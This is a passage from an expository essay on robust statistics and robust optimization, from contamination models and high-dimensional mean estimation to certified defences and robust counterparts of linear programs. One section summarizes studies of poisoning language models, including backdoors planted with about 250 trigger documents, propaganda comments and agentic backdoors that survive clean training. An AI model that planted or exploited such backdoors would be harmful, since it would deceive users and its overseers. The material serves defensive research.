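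The clipped ratio is the exact likelihood ratio of a least favourable pair of distributions, $Q_0$ from the neighbourhood of $p_0$ and $Q_1$ from the neighbourhood of $p_1$. Where the ratio is below its upper bound, $Q_0$ has density $(1-\eta)p_0$, and all its contamination lies where the ratio equals that bound. For any threshold below the bound, $Q_0$ therefore gives the observations above the threshold as much probability as any distribution in the neighbourhood of $p_0$ can. Those observations count as evidence for $p_1$, so $Q_0$ makes false alarms as likely as possible. $Q_1$ likewise makes misses as likely as possible, so the best test between $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ is minimax for testing between the two neighbourhoods.

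Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found out how general this is. For a set of distributions, let $w(A)$ be the highest probability that any member gives to the event $A$. For the contamination model, $w(A)=(1-\eta)P(A)+\eta$ for every non-empty $A$, where $P$ is the uncontaminated distribution. The function $w$ is 2-alternating if

$$w(A\cup B)+w(A\cap B)\le w(A)+w(B)$$

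for all events $A$ and $B$. When both sets of distributions come from 2-alternating functions of this kind (and meet some technical conditions), a single least favourable pair exists, and the minimax tests are ordinary Neyman–Pearson tests between its two members. Huber and Strassen add that the neighbourhoods statisticians customarily use all have this structure. Bednarski (1982) proved a converse, that sets which admit such least informative pairs must come from 2-alternating functions.

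The theorem reduces a comparison of two infinite families of distributions to a comparison of two fixed distributions, and it does not require any loss to be convex. It also covers perturbed inputs. If an attacker can move each input by at most ε, then $w(A)$ is the probability that an input starts within ε of $A$. This function is also 2-alternating, and Pydi and Jog's existence result relies on that fact. However, applying the theorem requires knowing both clean distributions, and someone training a classifier has only samples from them.

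## Is resisting corrupted training data the same as resisting perturbed inputs?

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers both call a method robust when altered data do it little harm, but they mean different alterations. In Huber's contamination model, a few observations may change without limit before fitting, and the aim is to protect an estimate. Adversarial training is meant to protect each prediction of a model already in use, when every input may change by up to ε.

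Resisting corrupted training data is different from resisting perturbed inputs, as a small example shows. The sample 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 has a mean and a median of 2. Replacing the 4 with 1,000 raises the mean to 201.2 but leaves the median at 2. Adding 0.5 to every value instead raises both to 2.5. The median offers no extra protection against this shift, because unshifted data with a centre 0.5 higher could contain exactly the same numbers.

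Small changes in the data can move the median more than the mean. If only the middle value moves, from 2 to 2.5, the median moves by 0.5 and the mean by 0.1. The mean never moves further than the data move on average, but the median can. Loh gives the classical measure of this weakness, the local-shift sensitivity, which is the largest ratio of a change in the influence function to the change in the observation that causes it. On normal data it is 1 for the mean, about 1.19 for Huber's estimator with a clipping point of 1.40, and infinite for the median, whose influence function jumps at the centre.

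### Clean data do not make a safe classifier

Suppose that cats and dogs differ a lot in one pixel and very little in 10,000 others. Measure brightness from mid-grey, and let every pixel carry independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average cat has 3 in the first pixel and 0.05 in each of the others, and the average dog has −3 and −0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each pixel by its average value for cats:

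$$s = 3x_1 + 0.05\,(x_2 + \dots + x_{10001}).$$

A cat's score averages $9 + 25 = 34$ with a standard deviation of about 5.8, so the classifier almost never errs.

If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, a tenth of the noise, the attack can lower the score by $0.1 \times (3 + 500) = 50.3$, to an average of −16.3, and the classifier then recognizes only 0.3 percent of the cats. A classifier that used only the first pixel would get 99.9 percent of unaltered pictures right and 99.8 percent of attacked ones.

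Outliers did not cause this failure. If the training set had contained gross errors, removing them all would have produced the same vulnerable classifier, because that classifier is the best one for clean pictures. It is vulnerable because it relies on pixels that are informative together but that an attacker can easily reverse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists features of this kind among the proposed explanations of adversarial examples in real networks, alongside local linearity and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

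Adversarial training has the opposite weakness. It minimizes an average over the training examples, and the logistic loss has no upper limit, so one mislabelled image with extreme enough pixel values can dominate the fit, as the 1,000 dominated the mean.

### Finding a centre in ten thousand dimensions

Huber's estimator protects the estimate of a single parameter, but a model of pictures or text has many. Suppose each observation consists of $d = 10{,}000$ independent normal measurements with variance 1, and 5 percent of the observations are bad. If we estimate the centre by taking the median of each measurement separately, one-sided errors can shift each median by 0.066, putting the estimate $0.066 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 6.6$ from the true centre. In general, if a fraction $\eta$ of the observations is bad, the error is of order $\eta\sqrt{d}$.

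Bad observations are also hard to spot in so many dimensions. If the true centre is zero and the bad observations average 0.6 in every coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.8, no single value looks odd. Their distance from the centre is typically $\sqrt{10{,}000\,(0.36 + 0.64)} = 100$, the same as for the good observations. Yet they shift the mean by $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 3$ and the coordinatewise median by about 3.4.

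Two groups independently found fast remedies in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, start from the observation that a few bad points can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie far out in the same direction. Suppose a share η of the data shifts the mean by a distance Δ. Those points must then lie Δ/η from the good ones on average, which adds

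$$\eta(1-\eta)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)^2 = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\Delta^2}{\eta}$$

to the variance in that direction. In the example this is 171, where the good data have a variance of 1. The algorithm finds the direction of largest variance, discards observations that lie too far out along it, and repeats until no direction looks suspicious. Along the guilty direction here, the bad observations sit near 60 and the good ones within a few units of zero, so one pass removes them.

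The same formula limits the error that remains when the algorithm stops. Deleting a share $\eta$ of clean, normally distributed data can change its variance by order $\eta\log(1/\eta)$, so an attacker can hide a change of about that size. Setting $\Delta^2/\eta$ equal to this amount gives an error of order $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$, which does not depend on the dimension.

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, first remove distant outliers and then split the directions into a low-variance half and a high-variance half. In the low-variance half, the bad points cannot have moved the mean much, so they use the ordinary mean. They repeat the procedure on the high-variance half until one direction is left, where they use the median. With 10,000 dimensions, this takes about 14 rounds.

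| Estimator | Order of the error caused by a share η of bad data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unlimited | Fast |
| Coordinatewise median | $\eta\sqrt{d}$ | Fast |
| Geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data | $\eta\sqrt{d}$ | Fast |
| Tukey median, the point that lies deepest in the data from every direction | $\eta$ | Time grows exponentially with $d$ |
| Lai and colleagues | $\eta\sqrt{\log d}$ | Polynomial time |
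| Diakonikolas and colleagues | $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ | Polynomial time |

These rates assume normal data with the same known variance in every direction, and they leave out sampling error. If the variances and correlations are unknown, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of $d^2/\eta^2$ observations, which is 40 billion in this example before constants. For distributions with only a bounded fourth moment, Lai and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below order $\eta^{3/4}$. Photographs are not normally distributed, so none of these numbers applies to them directly.

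### Certificates against poisoned data

Data poisoning is deliberate contamination, in which an attacker controls some of the training examples and can put anything in them. Some defences give a certificate, here a proof that poisoning up to a stated size cannot change a given prediction, even though a neural network's predictions are not an average that can simply be replaced with a robust average.

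A simple one is deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020. The designer uses a fixed rule to split the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and has them vote. An example that the attacker adds or deletes affects only one part and so changes at most one vote. Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture, 160 for "cat" and 90 for "dog". Switching 34 votes from "cat" to "dog" would still leave "cat" ahead by 126 to 124, so no 34 additions or deletions can change the prediction, whatever the added pictures contain. *Deep* in the name refers to the networks, but the argument would work for any classifier.

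This certificate says nothing about a changed input. An attacker who alters the picture itself can change all 250 votes at once.

Other work tries to certify the training procedure without splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) distinguishes unbounded attacks, which insert arbitrary examples, from bounded ones, and describes its approach as complementary to aggregation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework for standard training that is both sound (it never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change) and complete (it certifies every prediction that an attacker could not change). It solves problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks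 using f-Divergences* (2026) is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Huber's model measures an attacker's power by the share of the data they corrupt. The choice of unit matters for language models, which learn from text that anyone can post on the web. A tenth of a percent of a large training set is a lot of text, so if attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison.

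Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, scaling the training text with model size, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

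This result would be impossible for a median. If 250 of a million numbers are corrupted, the median moves by at most 0.0003 standard deviations, and if 250 of 20 million are corrupted, it moves by at most a twentieth of that.

A likely explanation is that a backdoor only has to change what the model does after the trigger, not any overall average. Almost all the training text that contains the trigger is poisoned, however much other text there is. Within that small set η is close to 1, and no estimator is robust to that much corruption. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution. Either way, a low overall share of bad data does not rule out bad behavior on rare inputs.

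The share of poisoned data still matters when the poison has to compete with ordinary text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied comments planted in public discussions to favour one of two rival entities. The comments made a model with 65 million parameters prefer the favoured entity more often, by 3.0 percentage points at a poisoned share of 0.001 percent, 9.5 points at 0.01 percent and 18.6 points at 0.1 percent.

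Halder and colleagues instead measured the general quality of language models, and found that the drop in quality on clean text follows a power of the poisoned share, η. For a smooth model the power should be 2, because poison shifts the parameters in proportion to η, and the clean loss, which is flat at its minimum, rises with the square of that shift. The powers they observed were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. In a simplified model, they get such powers from data whose rare, extreme examples carry useful information. A high clipping threshold keeps more of those examples but also lets in more poison, which is the same compromise Huber faced when choosing his clipping point.

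Studies of later training on clean data also differ in their results. After instruction tuning, the planted preferences shrank, and larger models kept less of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors in models trained to act as software agents can survive later clean training, and that at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1 percent they succeed more often in larger models.

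Certificates stated as a number of examples are therefore the right kind for backdoors, but they reduce model quality. To certify a prediction against 250 added documents, partition aggregation needs at least 501 classifiers that all agree. For the largest model in the 2025 experiments, each classifier would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) and would be much weaker than a model trained on all of them.

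### Does training for one help with the other?

Adversarial training helps against one kind of poisoning, in which an attacker moves every training picture by at most ε and leaves the labels alone. Each original picture then lies within ε of its altered version, so the worst loss within ε of the altered picture is at least the loss on the original. Adversarial training with radius ε on the altered set therefore minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary loss for the originals. To cover test-time attacks as well, the same argument needs training with radius 2ε, because such an attack can move an original by another ε, which may put it 2ε from the altered picture.

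The argument fails for backdoors whose trigger is a conspicuous patch or whose poisoned examples carry wrong labels. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) sums up experiments, beginning with one by Weng and co-workers in 2020, which found that models trained to resist certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on strong ones, and a conspicuous trigger is a strong pattern. The cat and dog example has a similar tradeoff. If an attacker can change only the first pixel, by any amount, moving the average cat to the boundary of the accurate classifier takes a change of 11.3, while moving it to the boundary of the classifier that resists small changes takes only 3.

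Neither property implies the other, so researchers have to test both. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes a joint defence and tests it separately on images with backdoor triggers, perturbed images and clean images.

### Theories that allow both

Corrupting training data and perturbing inputs both move probability from one place to another. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, however far it goes, so it describes outliers. A budget on the Wasserstein distance of order 1 limits the average distance that probability moves, so it describes small shifts of many points.

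In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019), Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Jacob Steinhardt use one idea, resilience, for both distances. For outliers, a distribution is resilient if deleting a small share of it cannot move its mean far. Their estimate is the mean of the resilient distribution closest to the corrupted data.

With η = 5 percent and unlimited data, the true distribution is within 5 percent of the corrupted one. The estimator's choice is at least as close to the corrupted one, so it differs from the true distribution by at most 10 percent. Deleting at most 10 percent from each then leaves the same distribution. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, deleting any 10 percent moves the mean by at most 0.195. If the estimator is restricted to distributions at least that resilient, the mean of its choice is within $2 \times 0.195 = 0.39$ of the true mean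 in any number of dimensions. This argument does not provide a fast way to find the closest distribution.

Wasserstein changes cannot move the mean further than they move the data on average, so the mean needs no protection, but other quantities, such as the variance, do. Moving one observation in a thousand by 100 shifts the data by only 0.1 on average but adds about 10 to the variance. Zhu and his co-authors extend resilience to Wasserstein changes and describe their guarantees as the first good ones under natural assumptions.

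*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) combines the two in a single problem, in which some of the data are outliers and the rest may have shifted by a limited Wasserstein distance. For data with tails like the normal distribution's, the paper bounds how much a share $\eta$ of outliers can distort the whole distribution, measured by the Wasserstein distance of order 1. This bound grows like $\eta\sqrt{d}$ when the dimension $d$ is large. A robust estimate of the mean avoids the factor of $\sqrt{d}$, but a general loss can depend on much more than the mean.

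## How can a constraint hold for infinitely many possible data and still be solved?

In robust optimization, the doubtful numbers are the coefficients of a planning problem. Suppose a factory makes $x_1$ units of one product and $x_2$ of another on a machine that can run for $b$ hours. If a unit takes $a_1$ or $a_2$ hours, the plan must satisfy

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 \le b.$$

A linear program minimizes a linear cost $c^\top x$ under constraints of this kind, written together as $Ax \le b$, where each row of $A$ holds the coefficients of one constraint. If every unit takes one hour, the plan $x = (3, 4)$ needs 7 hours. If units can take up to 10 percent longer, it may need up to 7.7 hours and not fit into a seven-hour shift.

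The robust counterpart of a linear program requires every constraint to hold for all data in the uncertainty set $U$:

$$\min_x \big\{\, c^\top x \;:\; Ax \le b \ \text{ for every } (A,b)\in U \,\big\}.$$

If the costs are uncertain too, the planner minimizes a new variable $t$ and requires $c^\top x \le t$ for every possible $c$.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) lists three assumptions behind this definition. The planner fixes all decisions before seeing the data, takes responsibility only for data inside $U$, and cannot tolerate any violation there. The last assumption is strong, but it is reasonable for some constraints. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) describes a chemical plant where each stage uses materials made in the previous stage. A plan that calls for more of a material than the previous stage yields can halt the whole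 process.

The difficulty is computational, because even a small square of possible values for $(a_1, a_2)$ contains infinitely many points, and each point adds a constraint. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski admit that solving such problems efficiently looks impossible at first glance.

### One constraint at a time

Allen Soyster's 1973 model avoided the difficulty by letting each column of $A$ vary in its own convex set. A column lists how much of each resource one product uses. Because the columns vary independently, they can all be at their worst at once. For plans with no negative quantities, the robust counterpart is then an ordinary linear program in which the largest possible value replaces each coefficient. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this case extremely conservative. They instead let each row vary in its own set, which can express the belief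 that the coefficients of one constraint are unlikely to be at their worst together.

Even then, the robust counterpart ignores any link between the data of different constraints. In one of their examples, two coefficients α and β lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and always add up to 2. The constraints are

$$\alpha x_1 + x_2 \ge 1,\qquad x_1 + \beta x_2 \ge 1,\qquad x_1 + x_2 = 1,\qquad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

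Anyone who knows α and β can satisfy all the constraints, with $(1,0)$ if α is at least 1 and with $(0,1)$ otherwise. No single plan works for all data, because the first constraint forces $x_1$ to be zero when α = 0.5, the second forces $x_2$ to be zero when β = 0.5, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ must add up to 1. It therefore matters whether the plan is chosen before or after the data are known, just as the order of moves matters in the games between classifiers and attackers. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that this difference disappears if the data of different constraints vary independently and the possible plans lie in a bounded region. The best robust plan then does no worse than a planner who knows the data would do in the worst single case.

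### Turning "for every" into "there exists"

Return to the factory, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, with a sum of at most 2.1. The plan $(3,4)$ needs the most time when $a = (1, 1.1)$, and that is 7.4 hours. To prove that no other point in the set is worse, multiply the inequality $a_1 + a_2 \le 2.1$ by 3 and add $a_2 \le 1.1$:

$$3a_1 + 4a_2 \;=\; 3(a_1+a_2) + a_2 \;\le\; 6.3 + 1.1 \;=\; 7.4.$$

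Two multipliers, 3 and 1, settle the matter for infinitely many data.

Linear programming duality guarantees that such a proof always exists. Let the uncertainty set be a polyhedron, the set of points $a$ that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities $Da \le d$. If the set is bounded and not empty, then

$$\max_{a}\{a^\top x : Da \le d\} \;=\; \min_{p}\{p^\top d : D^\top p = x,\; p\ge 0\}.$$

The vector $p$ holds one multiplier for each inequality. If $D^\top p = x$ and $p \ge 0$, then $a^\top x = p^\top Da \le p^\top d$, so every valid choice of multipliers gives an upper bound. This half of the statement is called weak duality. Strong duality, the half that is harder to prove, is that the best multipliers give a bound equal to the true maximum.

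The robust constraint requires the maximum on the left to be at most $b$. By duality, this is the same as requiring the minimum on the right to be at most $b$. But a minimum is at most $b$ as soon as a single $p$ achieves it. The planner can therefore replace the infinite list of constraints with

$$p^\top d \le b,\qquad D^\top p = x,\qquad p \ge 0,$$

and let the computer choose $p$ along with $x$. In the factory this means five multipliers, one for each side of the set:

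$$1.1p_1 + 1.1p_2 - 0.9p_3 - 0.9p_4 + 2.1p_5 \le b,\qquad p_1 - p_3 + p_5 = x_1,\qquad p_2 - p_4 + p_5 = x_2.$$

For the plan $(3,4)$, the multipliers $(0,1,0,0,3)$ reproduce the proof above. All the new constraints are linear, so the robust counterpart of a linear program is a somewhat larger linear program.

A more obvious method is to write one constraint for each corner of the set, because a linear function reaches its maximum over a bounded polyhedron at a corner. The factory's set has only five corners, but a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners and only $2n$ sides. For 27 uncertain coefficients, the planner would need either 134 million constraints, one for each corner, or 54 multipliers, one for each side.

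### Ellipsoids and matrix inequalities

The same argument works for sets with curved boundaries, where two kinds of constraint matter. A conic quadratic constraint requires the Euclidean length of a vector to be at most some number, where the vector and the number both depend linearly on the variables. A linear matrix inequality requires a symmetric matrix $M$, whose entries depend linearly on the variables, to be positive semidefinite, meaning that $z^\top Mz \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. A problem with a linear objective is called a conic quadratic program if its constraints are of the first kind and a semidefinite program if they are of the second. Both kinds of program are convex, and interior-point methods solve them efficiently.

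Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, state the central theorem. The robust counterpart of a linear program is

- a linear program if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set,
- a conic quadratic program if conic quadratic inequalities describe it, as they do for an ellipsoid or an intersection of ellipsoids,
- a semidefinite program if linear matrix inequalities describe it.

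The set must be bounded. In the second and third cases, some point must also strictly satisfy the constraints that describe the set, because duality can fail for curved sets without this condition. The size of the new problem grows only polynomially with the size of the set's description. El Ghaoui and his co-workers mainly studied the robust counterparts of semidefinite programs.

A robust linear program can, in theory, be solved efficiently for almost any reasonable convex set of possible data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski argue in their paper on uncertain linear programs that it is enough to have a fast routine that tests whether given data belong to the set and, if not, returns a plane separating them from it. They note that this guarantee does not ensure speed in practice, which is one reason they prefer ellipsoids.

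### A formula for one constraint

If the uncertainty set is a norm ball, the multipliers disappear and a formula remains. Let the true coefficients be $\bar a + u$, where $\bar a$ is the nominal vector and the error $u$ has norm at most $r$. The dual norm of $x$ is the largest value of $u^\top x$ over all $u$ with norm at most 1. Scaling $u$ by $r$ scales that value by $r$, so

$$\max_{\|u\|\le r}\,(\bar a + u)^\top x \;=\; \bar a^\top x + r\,\|x\|_* ,$$

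where $\|x\|_*$ denotes the dual norm. The constraint $\bar a^\top x + r\|x\|_* \le b$ therefore covers the whole ball.

For the maximum norm, the worst $u$ sets every entry to 1 or −1 to match the sign of $x_j$. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute values of $x$. For the Euclidean norm, the worst $u$ points in the direction of $x$, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $x$. With $\bar a = (1,1)$, $x = (3,4)$ and $r = 0.1$, the nominal left side is 7, and the two sets give

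$$7 + 0.1\,(3+4) = 7.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 7 + 0.1\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 7.5.$$

The worst point in the box is $(1.1, 1.1)$, and the worst point in the ball is $(1.06, 1.08)$. A shift of 7.6 hours is long enough for every point in the ball but not for every point in the box. The difference grows with the number of coefficients. For 100 products with one unit of each, the box adds 10 hours to a nominal 100, while the ball adds only 1.

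The same formula gave the largest drop in the two-pixel classifier's score, which was ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In that example, the pixels were the uncertain data and the weights were the decision.

Bertsimas and colleagues report the result for any norm. The maximum norm and the sum of absolute values give linear programs, and the Euclidean norm gives a conic quadratic program. *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial, 2012) extends the method to constraints that are concave in the data, where strong duality still holds under mild conditions. If the constraint is not concave, weak duality still gives a safe replacement, which may rule out good plans but never allows a bad one. Duality-based certificates for neural networks depend on this one-sided guarantee.

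### What small errors do to real designs

A standard test case is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring's signal to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the largest combined response at angles below 70 degrees above the plane of the rings. Between 77 and 90 degrees, the response must stay between 0.9 and 1. With the angles restricted to a grid, this is a linear program, and its solution has a sidelobe level of 0.018.

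No one can build an amplifier with exactly the computed weight. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas, giving each weight an independent random error of at most 0.1 percent. They compared the nominal design with two robust ones, both built for errors of up to 0.1 percent. The interval design guards against every combination of these errors. The ellipsoidal design guards against a smaller set of combinations, because independent errors rarely all take their worst values at once.

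| Design | Sidelobe level without errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The nominal design fails because it depends on enormous terms cancelling. Errors of 0.1 percent can produce a response of 536 only if the absolute contributions of the rings add up to more than 500,000 at some angle. In the perfect antenna, these contributions cancel to 0.018. The interval counterpart adds 0.1 percent of the absolute total to the sidelobe level, which penalizes designs that rely on huge cancelling terms. The ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level about 40 percent lower than the interval design and held up about as well against these random errors, but it has no guarantee against errors chosen by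 an opponent from the whole box.

The same cancellation occurs in industrial problems. PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables from the public NETLIB collection, has a constraint that requires a certain sum to be at least 23.39. At the computed optimum, one term that is presumably exact contributes 104,958, and the others contribute −104,935. Those others have coefficients such as −8.598819, which probably come from measurements. If they are wrong by 0.1 percent in the worst direction, the sum falls short by 104.9, or about 450 percent of the required value. Ben-Tal and colleagues also tried random errors of the same size, and the shortfall exceeded 150 percent in 18 percent of cases. (The 2002 survey ties these figures to errors of 0.01 percent, but the coefficients bear out 0.1 percent.)

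Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how sensitive the solutions of 90 NETLIB problems are to small data errors. With errors of only 0.01 percent, the usual solution violated some constraint by more than 50 percent in 13 problems. The violation exceeded 100 percent in six of those, and one constraint in PILOT4 was violated by up to 210,000 percent. Robust solutions for errors of 0.1 percent worsened the objective by less than 1 percent in every problem.

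The study had to guess which coefficients were uncertain, so it treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equation or was a simple fraction, and as uncertain otherwise. The failure count depends on that rule, which nobody checked against the factories behind the data. Still, the result would have to be far off for the usual solutions to look safe, since few industrial measurements are accurate to one part in ten thousand.

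Ben-Tal and Nemirovski attribute the small loss in the objective to practical problems often having many nearly optimal solutions. Ordinary methods return one at the edge of this region, where a small change in the data makes it infeasible, while the robust counterpart's solution lies further inside. Their 1998 paper gives the example of a cantilever arm made of thin bars. The arm's compliance measures its flexibility under load, so a stiffer arm has lower compliance. The best arm for the intended load had a compliance of 1, but a force a tenth as large in another direction raised it above 3,360. A robust design, computed by semidefinite programming, had a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load and at most 1.003 under the small forces.

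Protection sometimes worsens the objective by more than this. The antenna designed with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set has a sidelobe level 3.6 times the nominal level, although no one could have built an antenna that achieved it.

### Where the exact method breaks down

In all the cases above, the uncertain data enter each constraint linearly. If a constraint instead limits a sum of squares, $\|Ax\|_2^2 \le c$, and $A$ is uncertain, finding the worst case means maximizing a convex function of the data. Such a function can have a separate local maximum at every corner of the uncertainty set.

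Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove with a simple example that this can be hard. Let $A$ be a diagonal matrix with the vector $a$ on its diagonal, let $x = (1, \dots, 1)$ and let $c = 1$. The constraint then requires $\|a\|_2 \le 1$. If $a$ ranges over a parallelotope, which is a box with slanted sides, checking this one plan means checking whether the parallelotope fits inside the unit ball, which is NP-hard. The check is easy for an upright box centred at zero because all its corners are equally far from the centre. The corners of a slanted box can lie at different distances, and their number doubles with each dimension.

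When the constraint is quadratic in the uncertain data, a single ellipsoid is easier to handle than a polyhedron, the reverse of the linear case. This follows from the S-lemma. Let $P$ and $Q$ be quadratic forms, with $P$ positive somewhere. Then $Q$ is nonnegative wherever $P$ is nonnegative if and only if some multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ makes $Q - \lambda P$ nonnegative everywhere. If $P \ge 0$ describes the ellipsoid and $Q \ge 0$ the constraint, finding one multiplier again replaces checking every point in the ellipsoid, and the result is a semidefinite program.

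| Constraints | Uncertainty set | Robust counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polyhedron | Linear program |
| Linear | Ellipsoid or intersection of ellipsoids | Conic quadratic program |
| Convex quadratic | One ellipsoid | Semidefinite program |
| Convex quadratic | Polyhedron or intersection of ellipsoids | NP-hard in general |
| Linear matrix inequalities | Ellipsoid | NP-hard in general |
| Any of these | Convex hull of a short list of scenarios | Same type as the original, with one copy per scenario |

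The surveys differ on whether conic quadratic constraints are tractable when the data on both sides vary together within one ellipsoid. Bertsimas and colleagues list this case as NP-hard, while Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, list it as tractable. The S-lemma supports Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, because checking a plan means checking one linear and one quadratic condition over that ellipsoid.

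### Settling for a safe approximation

When the exact counterpart is out of reach, the planner can still look for multipliers. Suppose that for some plan the left side of a quadratic constraint is

$$f(u) = (u_1-u_2)^2 + (u_2-u_3)^2 + (u_1-u_3)^2,$$

where each error $u_i$ lies between −1 and 1. Expanding the squares gives $f(u) = 3(u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2) - (u_1+u_2+u_3)^2$. Dropping the last term, which is never positive, proves that $f(u) \le 9$. Here the multiplier is 3 for each of the three limits $u_i^2 \le 1$, and no other choice of multipliers gives a lower bound. But the true maximum is 8. It occurs at a corner, where the three errors are 1 or −1 and their sum is odd, so its square is at least 1. If the constraint allows 8.5, the plan is safe and the method rejects it anyway.

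An approximate robust counterpart is a tractable problem of this kind. Every plan that satisfies it is robust, but it may exclude some robust plans. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measure this loss by the "level of conservativeness", which is at most α if no plan excluded by the approximation is robust to errors up to α times as large. In the example, α = 1.07 is enough, because enlarging the errors by 7 percent raises the true maximum from 8 to 9.16, which is above every limit that the method cannot prove.

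For convex quadratic constraints with box uncertainty, the semidefinite approximation has a level of at most π/2 (about 1.57), whatever the size of the problem. If the approximation rejects a plan for errors of up to 2 percent, some errors of at most 3.15 percent would make the plan violate its constraints. For a single ellipsoid the level is 1, so the approximation is exact. For an intersection of ellipsoids the level grows very slowly with the set's complexity, and stays below 6.1 even when the ranks of the matrices describing the ellipsoids add up to 15 million.

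Ben-Tal and Nemirovski defend such factors by noting that planners usually know the size of their errors only roughly. A designer who cannot say whether a part is accurate to 2 or 3 percent loses little from a factor of 1.57. But the factor applies to the size of the errors, not the cost of the plan. If protection against 3 percent errors is impossible or much more expensive than protection against 2 percent, the approximation may be very expensive, and the level of conservativeness does not show this.

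## What did robust optimization lose when it was applied to neural networks?

Machine-learning researchers were using robust optimization a decade before anyone found adversarial examples in deep networks. Their classifiers were mostly linear, so they could compute the worst case exactly or bound it from above.

In 2002 Gert Lanckriet and co-workers introduced the minimax probability machine, which separates two classes using only the average and covariance of each. It minimizes the worst-case error rate over all distributions with those averages and covariances. If the boundary lies three standard deviations from a class average, at most 10 percent of that class can fall on the wrong side, whatever its distribution. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis trained classifiers against an opponent who deletes a fixed number of features from each input, as a spammer might drop telltale words.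 The worst deletion removes the features that count most towards the right answer, and duality turns training into a single convex problem.

### A classifier that was robust all along

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(1-ys,\,0)$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The loss is zero only if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Training also penalizes large weights, usually to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty also protects against an attacker who divides a fixed perturbation budget among the training examples.

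Let the attacker move example $i$ by $\delta_i$, with norms that add up to at most $c$. Moving one example by $\delta$ worsens its score by at most $\|w\|_*\|\delta\|$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, and raises its hinge loss by no more than that. The total loss therefore rises by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The attacker can reach this limit by spending the whole budget on a misclassified example, whose loss already rises at the full rate. So if no linear classifier gets every example right,

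$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b),\,0\big)\;=\;\sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b),\,0\big)+c\,\|w\|_*.$$

With the Euclidean norm, the right side is equivalent to the standard training objective.

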